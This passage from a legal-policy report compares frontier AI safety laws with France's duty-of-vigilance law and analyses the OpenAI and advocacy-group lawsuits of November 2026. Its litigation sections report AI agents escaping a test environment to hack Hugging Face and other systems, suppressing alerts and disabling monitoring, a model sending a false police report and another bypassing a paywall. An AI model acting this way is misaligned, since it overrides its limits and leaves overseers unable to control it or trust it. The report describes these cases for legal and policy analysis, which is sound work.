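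SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, [and] comply with" its framework. A developer whose framework promised outside testing before every release would break the law if it skipped a test, but one that promised only to consider outside testing could decide against it and still comply. SB 53 rewards vague promises more strongly than the French law does, because it requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to each topic but does not require the safeguards to be reasonable or effective.

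Lawmakers wrote in the act's opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but they did not make this a duty.

Violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The offences are fairly precise, such as failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement or departing from the developer's own framework. California therefore avoided much of the vagueness that led the French Constitutional Council to strike out fines, but it did so partly by letting each developer write the rules that the state enforces against it.

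### Near misses and safety staff

Frontier developers, whether large or not, must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 does not require developers to report most near misses. They must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The main exception, which they must report even if no one is hurt, is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Other developers could learn a great deal from a thwarted theft or a brief loss of control, but SB 53 lets the company decide whether to tell anyone.

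Outsiders will see little of what developers report, because incident reports and the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers normally send every three months are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the state must publish an annual overview that anonymises and combines the information.

SB 53 gives its strongest individual rights to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain colleagues, about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on any investigation and report to directors every quarter.

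In California, safety staff who suffer retaliation for reporting a concern can sue, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. French campaigners sought a similar reversal of the burden of proof for victims but didn't get it. Safety staff are more likely than any victim to know what a developer left out of its plan, but this right protects their jobs and does not let them ask a judge to correct the plan.

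SB 53 gives people harmed by a model no comparable right, but it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". They can still sue for negligence, and some people are already suing developers under older rules.

### SB 1047 would have required reasonable care

A year earlier, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of the later law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

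SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol and to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In judging whether a developer had taken that care, a court could have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. The protocol would have been only evidence of care, so a developer that faithfully followed a poor one could still have been at fault, as it could be under the French law.

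That comparison with other developers would have partly solved the problem of a company writing its own standard, but it would not have helped if all developers had been equally careless.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought injunctions and damages as well as penalties. But victims would have had no private right of action, so even that bill followed only part of the French model. Newsom objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 also uses a size threshold, so its main concession to critics was to drop the duty of care.

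Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 before adopting it. An earlier version required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. In place of audits, the final act only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

### New York and Illinois add supervision and audits

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties without enough detail, and signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would revise it. The replacement, signed on 27 March 2026, drops the ban and, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, aligns the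 act with SB 53. The revised act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

It uses the same thresholds and almost the same list of topics for the framework. The developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. This wording might make it slightly easier for the state to challenge a vague framework.

The bigger difference is that New York is setting up a dedicated supervisory office in its Department of Financial Services, which has years of experience with cybersecurity rules. The office can write further regulations, and large developers must pay its costs. They must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days.

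The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the Attorney General sue a developer that breaks the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. The act also preserves existing remedies, as SB 53 does, but it adds that a large developer may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. It expressly rules out a private right of action for violations.

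In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, and that the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. The law also excludes a private right of action, according to the official synopsis on LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

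The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days.

These rules deal with some of the ways auditors go wrong, although the developer still chooses and pays its own auditor. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which in practice means whether it has a framework and follows it. An Illinois auditor could make the same mistake as the Nimrod-era military auditors, who checked the process but not the argument, and still meet the terms of the bill.

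### The EU requires developers to reduce the risks

The EU AI Act goes further than the American laws by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", not only to describe how they do so. These are large-scale risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition is much broader than California's and sets no minimum number of deaths.

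The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

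A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework for managing systemic risks and a report on each model. They must consider four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show how it does so.

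Signatories send their framework and model reports to the AI Office. They have to publish summaries only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European citizens may therefore never see the full documents, whereas a French campaign group can read a company's vigilance plan and ask a court to have it corrected.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On this point the Commission has more power than a French vigilance court, because Paris judges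 have refused to choose a company's safety measures.

The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, although national law and the EU's product liability rules may help some of them. However, the Act is on the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions, including for injunctions, when a breach harms consumers' collective interests. It is uncertain whether they could bring such actions over systemic-risk duties, because the Commission has exclusive power to enforce those duties and many catastrophic harms would not be consumer disputes. If courts allowed these actions, they would resemble the French injunction more than anything in the American laws.

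### The OECD includes remedy but relies on goodwill

The OECD's due diligence guidance for AI, published in February 2026, comes from the same tradition as the French law. It applies the OECD's general approach to responsible business to companies that supply, develop or use AI. The process has six steps:

1. make responsible conduct part of the company's policies and management;
2. identify and assess actual and possible harms;
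3. stop, prevent or reduce them;
4. track whether the measures work;
5. communicate what the company has done;
6. provide a remedy for harm, or cooperate in one, when appropriate.

The second to fifth steps broadly match what the AI laws require. The sixth has no counterpart in SB 53, RAISE or the systemic-risk rules of the AI Act. The OECD process extends to business relationships, which makes it better suited than the CSDDD to harm that occurs after a developer has sold access to its model.

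The guidance is voluntary. Someone who thinks a company has ignored the underlying OECD Guidelines can complain to a national contact point, a government office that offers mediation but can't order the company to pay. A judge looking for a standard of reasonable care in AI could still draw on the guidance, as the Paris judges drew on the OECD Guidelines in the TotalEnergies case.

### How the laws compare with a vigilance plan

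| | Duty of Vigilance Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | CSDDD after Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk mapping | Severe risks, ranked | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Systemic risks | Human rights and environmental harms |
| Checks on subsidiaries and suppliers | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Preventive measures | Must be appropriate | Developer chooses and must follow them | Developer chooses and must follow them | Must reduce systemic risks | Must be appropriate |
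| Alert mechanism | Yes, set up with unions | Anonymous channel for safety staff | No internal channel | Separate EU whistleblower rules | Complaints procedure |
| Monitoring | Published yearly | Yearly review | Yearly review | Throughout the model's life | Periodic |
| Who can enforce the plan | Anyone with a legal interest | Attorney General | Attorney General | Commission; perhaps consumer groups | National authorities |
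| Orders to correct the plan | Yes, from a court | None provided | None provided | Yes, from the Commission | Yes, from national authorities |
| Compensation under the law itself | Yes | No | No | No | Left to national law |

AI law has therefore broadly adopted the plan without liability to victims, though the American states have adopted only part of the plan. They require developers to write a document and keep the promises in it, while the French law also lets a judge assess whether those promises are adequate. If a legislature only added a right to damages to SB 53, victims could sue when a developer broke its promises but would still struggle to challenge promises that were inadequate.

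The lack of a duty to check suppliers matters less for AI than it would for clothing, because the AI developer creates much of the danger itself. It still leaves gaps, for example when a contractor handles sensitive model weights or a cloud company operates the computers that run the model.

### Congress could still override the states

Federal law can displace state law, which American lawyers call *pre-emption*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

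In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. DWT names SB 53 and RAISE as possible targets. Such an order does not itself repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal pre-emption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). As of early December 2026, SB 53 appears to remain in force, and Congress does not seem to have passed a law displacing it.

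In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress offered a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. It would have created federal duties much like those in SB 53 and stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would also have let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions, and made each day of a violation a separate offence with a fine of up to $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws.

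The draft also required licensed outside organisations to assess both whether a developer had complied and whether its measures against catastrophic risk were adequate. This would have addressed the main weakness of the Illinois audits, but it would still have given victims no new right to compensation.

The sponsors turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They proposed it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They kept the outside audits and narrowed the pre-emption clause, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

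The wording of any such clause would affect which kind of due diligence law a state could adopt. The June draft would have blocked laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws of general application or laws about how companies offer and use AI after release. It could therefore have blocked a French-style duty written only for frontier developers, or at least its rules on training and testing. Ordinary negligence claims would have survived, and a due diligence law covering every large company, including AI developers, probably would have too.

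## What have the first frontier AI safety plans and lawsuits shown?

Reviewers rated the first frontier AI safety plans poorly, partly because the plans rarely specified when a developer would stop. In November 2026, two large lawsuits followed over AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its agents, and four advocacy groups asked a judge to stop five companies from developing new models. Both complaints cite older laws on their title pages, not SB 53. No court seems to have ruled in either case, so the claims remain allegations except where the companies have confirmed them.

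### The first plans scored poorly

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers had promised governments they would say what level of risk they considered intolerable and how they would stay below it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises that work. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, which suggests that the low scores weren't only due to demanding criteria.

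Nearly every framework had the same gaps. Companies set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept, did not say which capabilities would make them pause development, and had no systematic way to look for dangers they had not thought of. The scores measure only the documents, so they can't show whether a company with a weak framework was careful in practice or whether one with a better framework followed it.

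For its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had a panel of experts grade eight companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its preparations to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. Both reviews describe the industry just before California began to penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks.

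### Promises to stop became weaker

SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less, because they have to comply with the frameworks they publish. A developer can limit its legal exposure by putting more ambitious commitments in a separate, voluntary document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. If the state accepts that separation, Anthropic could depart from the voluntary policy without violating the statute.

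In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy. It dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities, arguing that pausing would achieve little while competitors kept training. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

Competition explains this at least as well as the new law does. Anthropic loosened the document it describes as voluntary, not the one it wrote for California. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Two companies are also too few to establish a trend.

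### An early dispute over what a framework promised

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyber tasks. The group said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with that level of cyber capability, to guard against them acting contrary to their developer's intentions, and that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

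OpenAI denied any breach. It said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

This dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a standard that the company wrote itself. Under ordinary contract law, judges often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. SB 53 doesn't require judges to read a framework this way, so a developer may benefit from its own unclear drafting. SB 53 also gave The Midas Project no way to take the question to a judge, whereas a French campaign group could have done so over a vigilance plan.

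### The attack behind California's lawsuit

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". California and OpenAI agree that the attack happened but disagree about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

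The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models. The state alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it sells but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

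The state uses that account to argue that OpenAI's monitoring had failed, although not knowing about the attack might seem to excuse OpenAI for not stopping it. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", since OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. Due diligence laws similarly count a company's failure to look for risks against it.

The complaint also says that OpenAI's agents were later found to have gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and to have compromised some of OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the state, OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure does not measure severity, and 80 brief escapes would be much less serious than 80 attacks like the one in July.

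### What California wants from OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, about two months after his office said it was investigating. The title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance statute. A public nuisance is something that endangers or interferes with a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's water.

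The two statutes support different arguments. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state says that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI in fact "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The nuisance argument does not depend on what OpenAI said. If OpenAI's testing endangers the public, the state can ask a judge to make the company remove the danger.

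California courts have applied nuisance law to large industries before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a ruling that paint companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes even though they knew it was hazardous. This may explain why California stresses that OpenAI acted "knowingly". But the court may find the danger in the OpenAI case harder to treat as a nuisance, because much of it lies in future experiments, whereas the lead paint was already on people's walls.

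Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and he wants the company to give up any profits from the conduct he objects to. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also reports a claim for monetary damages, but the complaint's title mentions civil penalties and equitable relief instead.

The penalties could be small. *California v. OpenAI*, a blog post by the compliance firm Digital Compliance Bureau, puts them at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted something else, such as misleading statements. Even so, the order to change OpenAI's testing probably matters more than the penalties.

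OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents act against the company's instructions or goals.

The first point has some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was among those that testified. But a shared weakness is a poor defence if the whole industry has been careless, and it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI overstated its controls to the public.

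### Why California may have needed older law

SB 53 seems the most relevant law for this case because it covers models used only inside a company as well as released ones. California's suit may draw on it through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an unfair practice.

SB 53 has two drawbacks as the main basis for a suit, though. It allows penalties but not orders to change how a developer works, and Bonta mainly wants such an order. It also deals with catastrophic risk, and an attack on one company's servers may fall well short of the act's definition. The state would have to show that OpenAI broke a commitment to address catastrophic risk, or misled people about that risk.

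It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53. The introduction to California's complaint describes intrusions but no injuries, so the duty would probably depend on the act's exception for models that deceive their developer. Lawyers could argue at length about how that exception applies to agents that escape from a cybersecurity test.

The state therefore had to ask OpenAI for much of the information. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If an attorney general with subpoena powers has trouble getting a full list of incidents, an injured person or a campaign group would probably have much more trouble.

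Other authorities are also using older law. According to Boone, at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused its users, including by encouraging paranoia and suicide. The Florida Attorney General sued in June under the state's deceptive-practices act and common law. These cases concern conversations with a released product, so they offer little evidence about catastrophic risk. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. Its inquiry reportedly covers safety incidents and safeguards.

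### Four groups ask for a halt

Four days before California sued, a coalition of nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the online child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

| | California's suit | Advocacy groups' suit |
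|---|---|---|
| Filed | 16 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Defendants | OpenAI's foundation and its company | Five AI developers |
| Laws cited on the title page | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute | Unfair Competition Law |
| Main order sought | Changes to OpenAI's practices | A halt to developing and deploying new models |
| Money sought | Civil penalties and surrender of profits | None named on the title page |

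Advocacy groups suing AI companies accuse them of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). These accusations closely follow California's legal definition of a nuisance. The groups seem to be using the Unfair Competition Law to bring a nuisance argument that the state can make directly. They want new models frozen until the companies can address the risks (Slashdot, 2026, *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models*).

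The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with the July attack and adds incidents that news organisations had reported at other companies. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. In another, a model got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. The complaint cites reports that companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and similar events. Some of these events may have been minor or stayed within a test environment, so the reports don't establish that thousands of attacks succeeded.

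The groups also rely on the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements prove that the companies know about the danger, but they are weaker evidence of its size. Amodei's figure is a personal estimate, and a company that sells shares has a legal incentive to list every serious risk because investors may sue if it leaves one out. The incidents are better evidence that current controls fail, but the groups have to connect a false police report or a bypassed paywall to a risk grave enough to justify stopping an industry.

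The four groups also have to show standing, meaning that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI models. Their claim is plausible, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. But the association was responding to one specific policy, and the AI companies will probably argue that at least some of these groups exist to campaign about AI.

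An association can sue under the French law without having lost anything, but the law offers a much narrower remedy. Paris judges refused even to set an emissions target for TotalEnergies, while the groups in California want a judge to stop five companies from building their main product. California courts have sometimes declined to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of economic policy, and the companies can point out that lawmakers chose transparency rather than a ban in SB 53. The groups seem more likely to win a limited order, for example on how companies isolate the agents they test, than the halt they asked for.

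### Published promises became evidence

The lawsuits offer some evidence that public safety commitments help outsiders. California can compare what OpenAI said about monitoring and secure testing with what happened in July. Without those statements, the claim that OpenAI misled the public would be much weaker. According to the complaint, OpenAI had also warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

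But these statements serve as evidence of deception and knowledge, and the standard of conduct comes from older law. The groups also say that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm. If that is right, enforcing the existing plans more strictly would not achieve what the groups want, because the plans themselves are inadequate. SB 53 does not directly address that complaint.

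Deception law also lets a company reduce its legal exposure by saying less, a weakness it shares with SB 53. OpenAI could have avoided part of California's case by never describing its test environments as secure. This tactic is less effective against a public nuisance claim, which depends on whether an activity is dangerous, not on whether the company described it accurately. A duty to take reasonable preventive measures, as in the French law, would have a similar advantage, and the state would not have to stretch a doctrine that judges developed for polluted rivers and blocked roads.

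Bonta also cites two of OpenAI's recent disclosures. Boone reports that in early October the company said agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures are useful to other developers, who may have the same problems, but they now appear in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta can reasonably reply that OpenAI continued its experiments despite knowing this. Still, lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to run the studies at all.

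A company would find it harder to avoid the state's argument about cost by staying silent. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announces the suit, the California Attorney General argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. An order to test more safely could reduce those costs in future, but it would not repay a hospital, a library or a small company that had already spent money repairing its systems. Each would need its own claim.

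## Could someone harmed by an AI system win a claim over a defective plan?

Someone harmed by an AI system could probably win a claim over a defective plan if the developer knew about a serious danger and either ignored it or relied on a weak safeguard. The victim would also have to show that a better plan would have prevented or reduced the harm. No court seems to have decided a case like this, so the example below is hypothetical.

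A criminal uses a company's AI model to write malicious software and break into a hospital's network. The hospital shuts down for nine days. Surgeons cancel operations, some patients get worse, and the harm comes to €10 million. The police never find the criminal. The country has a due diligence law for frontier AI developers that copies the French law except for its headcount thresholds, and the hospital and its patients sue the developer.

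As in the Yves Rocher case, the claimants have to prove fault, harm and causation. Harm is the easiest to prove. The law protects people's health and safety, so it covers the patients, although each would need medical evidence that the delay made their condition worse. It doesn't mention a hospital's repair bills, but the Yves Rocher judges compensated workers for their lost jobs as well as for the violation of their union rights, so financial losses that follow from a protected harm can count.

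### Was the developer at fault?

Whether the claim succeeds depends on what the developer wrote in its plan and what it did about the danger. The following versions all involve the same attack.

**The developer had seen the danger in its own tests but left it out of its risk mapping.** The hospital has its best chance in this version. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026) held that Yves Rocher could not have been unaware of the threat to union members in Turkey, given the warnings it had received. Test results showing that a model can write working attack software would be at least as damaging to the developer as those warnings were to Yves Rocher. Neither a usage policy nor safeguards added after the attack would make up for the omission.

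The hospital would first have to obtain those results. Yves Rocher itself gave the court the internal emails that undermined its defence. It also relied on a consultant's 2012 report, which it said had revealed no risk, but the judges found a warning about unions in it. A more careful developer might hand over less, and French claimants have much weaker rights to an opponent's documents than American claimants do.

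Published material could fill part of the gap. The judges in the TotalEnergies case used the company's own disclosures against it, and Debevoise advises companies to keep their vigilance plans consistent with their other public statements. If a developer described a model's hacking skills when it released the model but left them out of its plan, the hospital could point to the inconsistency. A developer would not be safe just because it had never tested for hacking. The Yves Rocher judges relied partly on public reports about Turkey, and a court could use published research on AI and cyberattacks in the same way.

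Suppose the plan's risk mapping ranked cyberattacks near the top, but its only safeguard against them was a clause in the terms of use prohibiting hacking. In the TotalEnergies case, the Paris Court of Justice (2026) said that judges can check whether a plan's measures are reasonable, concrete and suited to the risks it lists. The clause is unlikely to meet that standard, because criminals will ignore it.

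The hospital would still need something to compare the plan with. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If other developers monitored accounts for signs of hacking and this one did not, the hospital would have a good argument.

A hospital harmed by an AI system might have a claim even if no developer monitored accounts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Monitoring accounts costs far more than a radio, but a court could weigh that cost against a hospital shutdown in the same way.

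**The developer took reasonable measures, and they failed.** It trained the model to refuse requests for malicious software, hired outsiders to try to get around the safeguards, and monitored accounts. The criminal split the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them across a dozen accounts.

The hospital loses. The law compensates only for harm that compliance would have avoided, and the developer complied by making the reasonable efforts that an obligation of means requires. The patients are as ill as in the other versions, but the only person who owes them compensation is a criminal whom nobody can find. The patients would have to rely on insurance or public funds, unless the legislature had chosen strict liability.

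The Paris judges accepted this limit in the Yves Rocher case, saying that the law does not oblige companies to prevent or reduce every harmful effect of their business. However, a measure that was reasonable at launch may not stay reasonable. The plan must include a system for checking whether measures work, so if the developer had seen the same trick in a smaller attack two months earlier and changed nothing, the hospital would have a claim again.

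**The developer had published the model's weights, and someone else removed the safeguards.** Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. The developer can't take the weights back or see who is using them, so any fault lies in the decision to publish. The hospital would ask whether the developer had considered that people would remove the safeguards, and whether it had tested the model without them. A plan that assessed only the protected version would have a serious gap. But if the developer had tested the unprotected version and found it no more useful to hackers than models they could already download, a court might well decide the developer had taken reasonable care.

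California's SB 53 also treats publishing weights as a decision that needs review. In AGORA's text of the act, "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify, and large developers must describe how they review their safeguards before deployment. But the act probably doesn't cover the person who removed the safeguards, because retraining a finished model usually takes only a small fraction of the computing power needed to qualify as a frontier developer.

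If the criminal had stolen the weights, the developer's security would matter most. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by third parties, and infer that AI companies should stay responsible for harm from their systems even when others misuse them. But the comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that a developer with poor security should pay for the results of a theft.

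### Does a customer's crime "result from" the developer's activities?

A developer with a very poor plan would still owe nothing if the law did not cover harm caused by its customers. The French law covers harm resulting from the activities of a company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, and a customer who uses an AI system to commit a crime is none of these. The TotalEnergies judges faced the same problem with drivers who burn petrol. They held that the emissions result from the company's own activities because the company has a strong causal link to them and can influence them.

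The causal link is weaker for an AI model than for oil. Almost all the fuel sold is burnt, but breaking into a hospital is one of countless things people can do with a model, and the developer prohibits it. A general-purpose model is more like steel in its range of uses. The UK Supreme Court contrasted steel with oil in *Finch*, the decision that the Paris judges quoted, because steel has so many uses that a steelworks may not be responsible for the effects of the products others make from it.

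The hospital's best answer is that with so many users, the developer can be sure some will misuse the model, even if it can't predict which ones. If one user in a million attempted a serious cyberattack, a model with 500 million users would be used in 500 attempts. That makes misuse foreseeable, but the Paris judges stressed inevitability, and the number of users doesn't make any particular attack inevitable.

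The hospital has a stronger argument about influence than the climate campaigners had. TotalEnergies can change what it sells, but it can't stop a driver from burning petrol. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request and close the account, though it loses that control if it publishes the weights. A court that cared most about influence would probably hold that the law covers the attack, and one that insisted on inevitability would not. The legislature could settle the matter by naming foreseeable misuse in the statute.

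American courts deal with similar facts by asking whether the criminal's act breaks the link between the defendant and the harm. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly hold that it does so only if the defendant could not have foreseen the act. Developers have warned publicly about AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they would struggle to call one unforeseeable, particularly if they had listed it in a risk mapping. But some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, because the judges thought liability would be socially undesirable or hard to administer. States have disagreed about whether gun makers should be liable, and they could also disagree about AI developers.

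### Would a better plan have prevented the attack?

According to *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024), legal scholars writing about AI liability have largely avoided causation because it is so hard to decide whether AI caused a particular accident. A hospital harmed by a criminal may not even know that the criminal used a model. If it finds out, it has to show that the model's help mattered, that a proper safeguard would have blocked that help, and that the criminal would not have succeeded some other way.

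The developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. French courts generally accept that defence in full only if the third party's act was both unforeseeable and impossible to resist. The wording of the vigilance law also helps the hospital, because it covers harm that compliance would have avoided. Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people like this criminal.

A court that followed the Yves Rocher judgment might award the full €10 million if it found that the developer knew of the danger and had the means to act. That reasoning fits the hospital's case badly, because a developer can only make an attack harder, whereas a parent company can order its subsidiary's managers to stop dismissing people. Compensation for loss of chance would be more accurate.

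Suppose an expert replays the criminal's recorded requests against the same model with the safeguard that the plan should have included. The safeguard stops the attack in 80 runs out of 100. The expert also estimates that, if blocked, the criminal would have had a 50% chance of succeeding with another tool. The safeguard would have had a 40% chance of preventing the harm (0.8 × 0.5), so the court awards 40% of the €10 million loss, or €4 million.

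Many American courts would instead ask whether the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and award everything or nothing:

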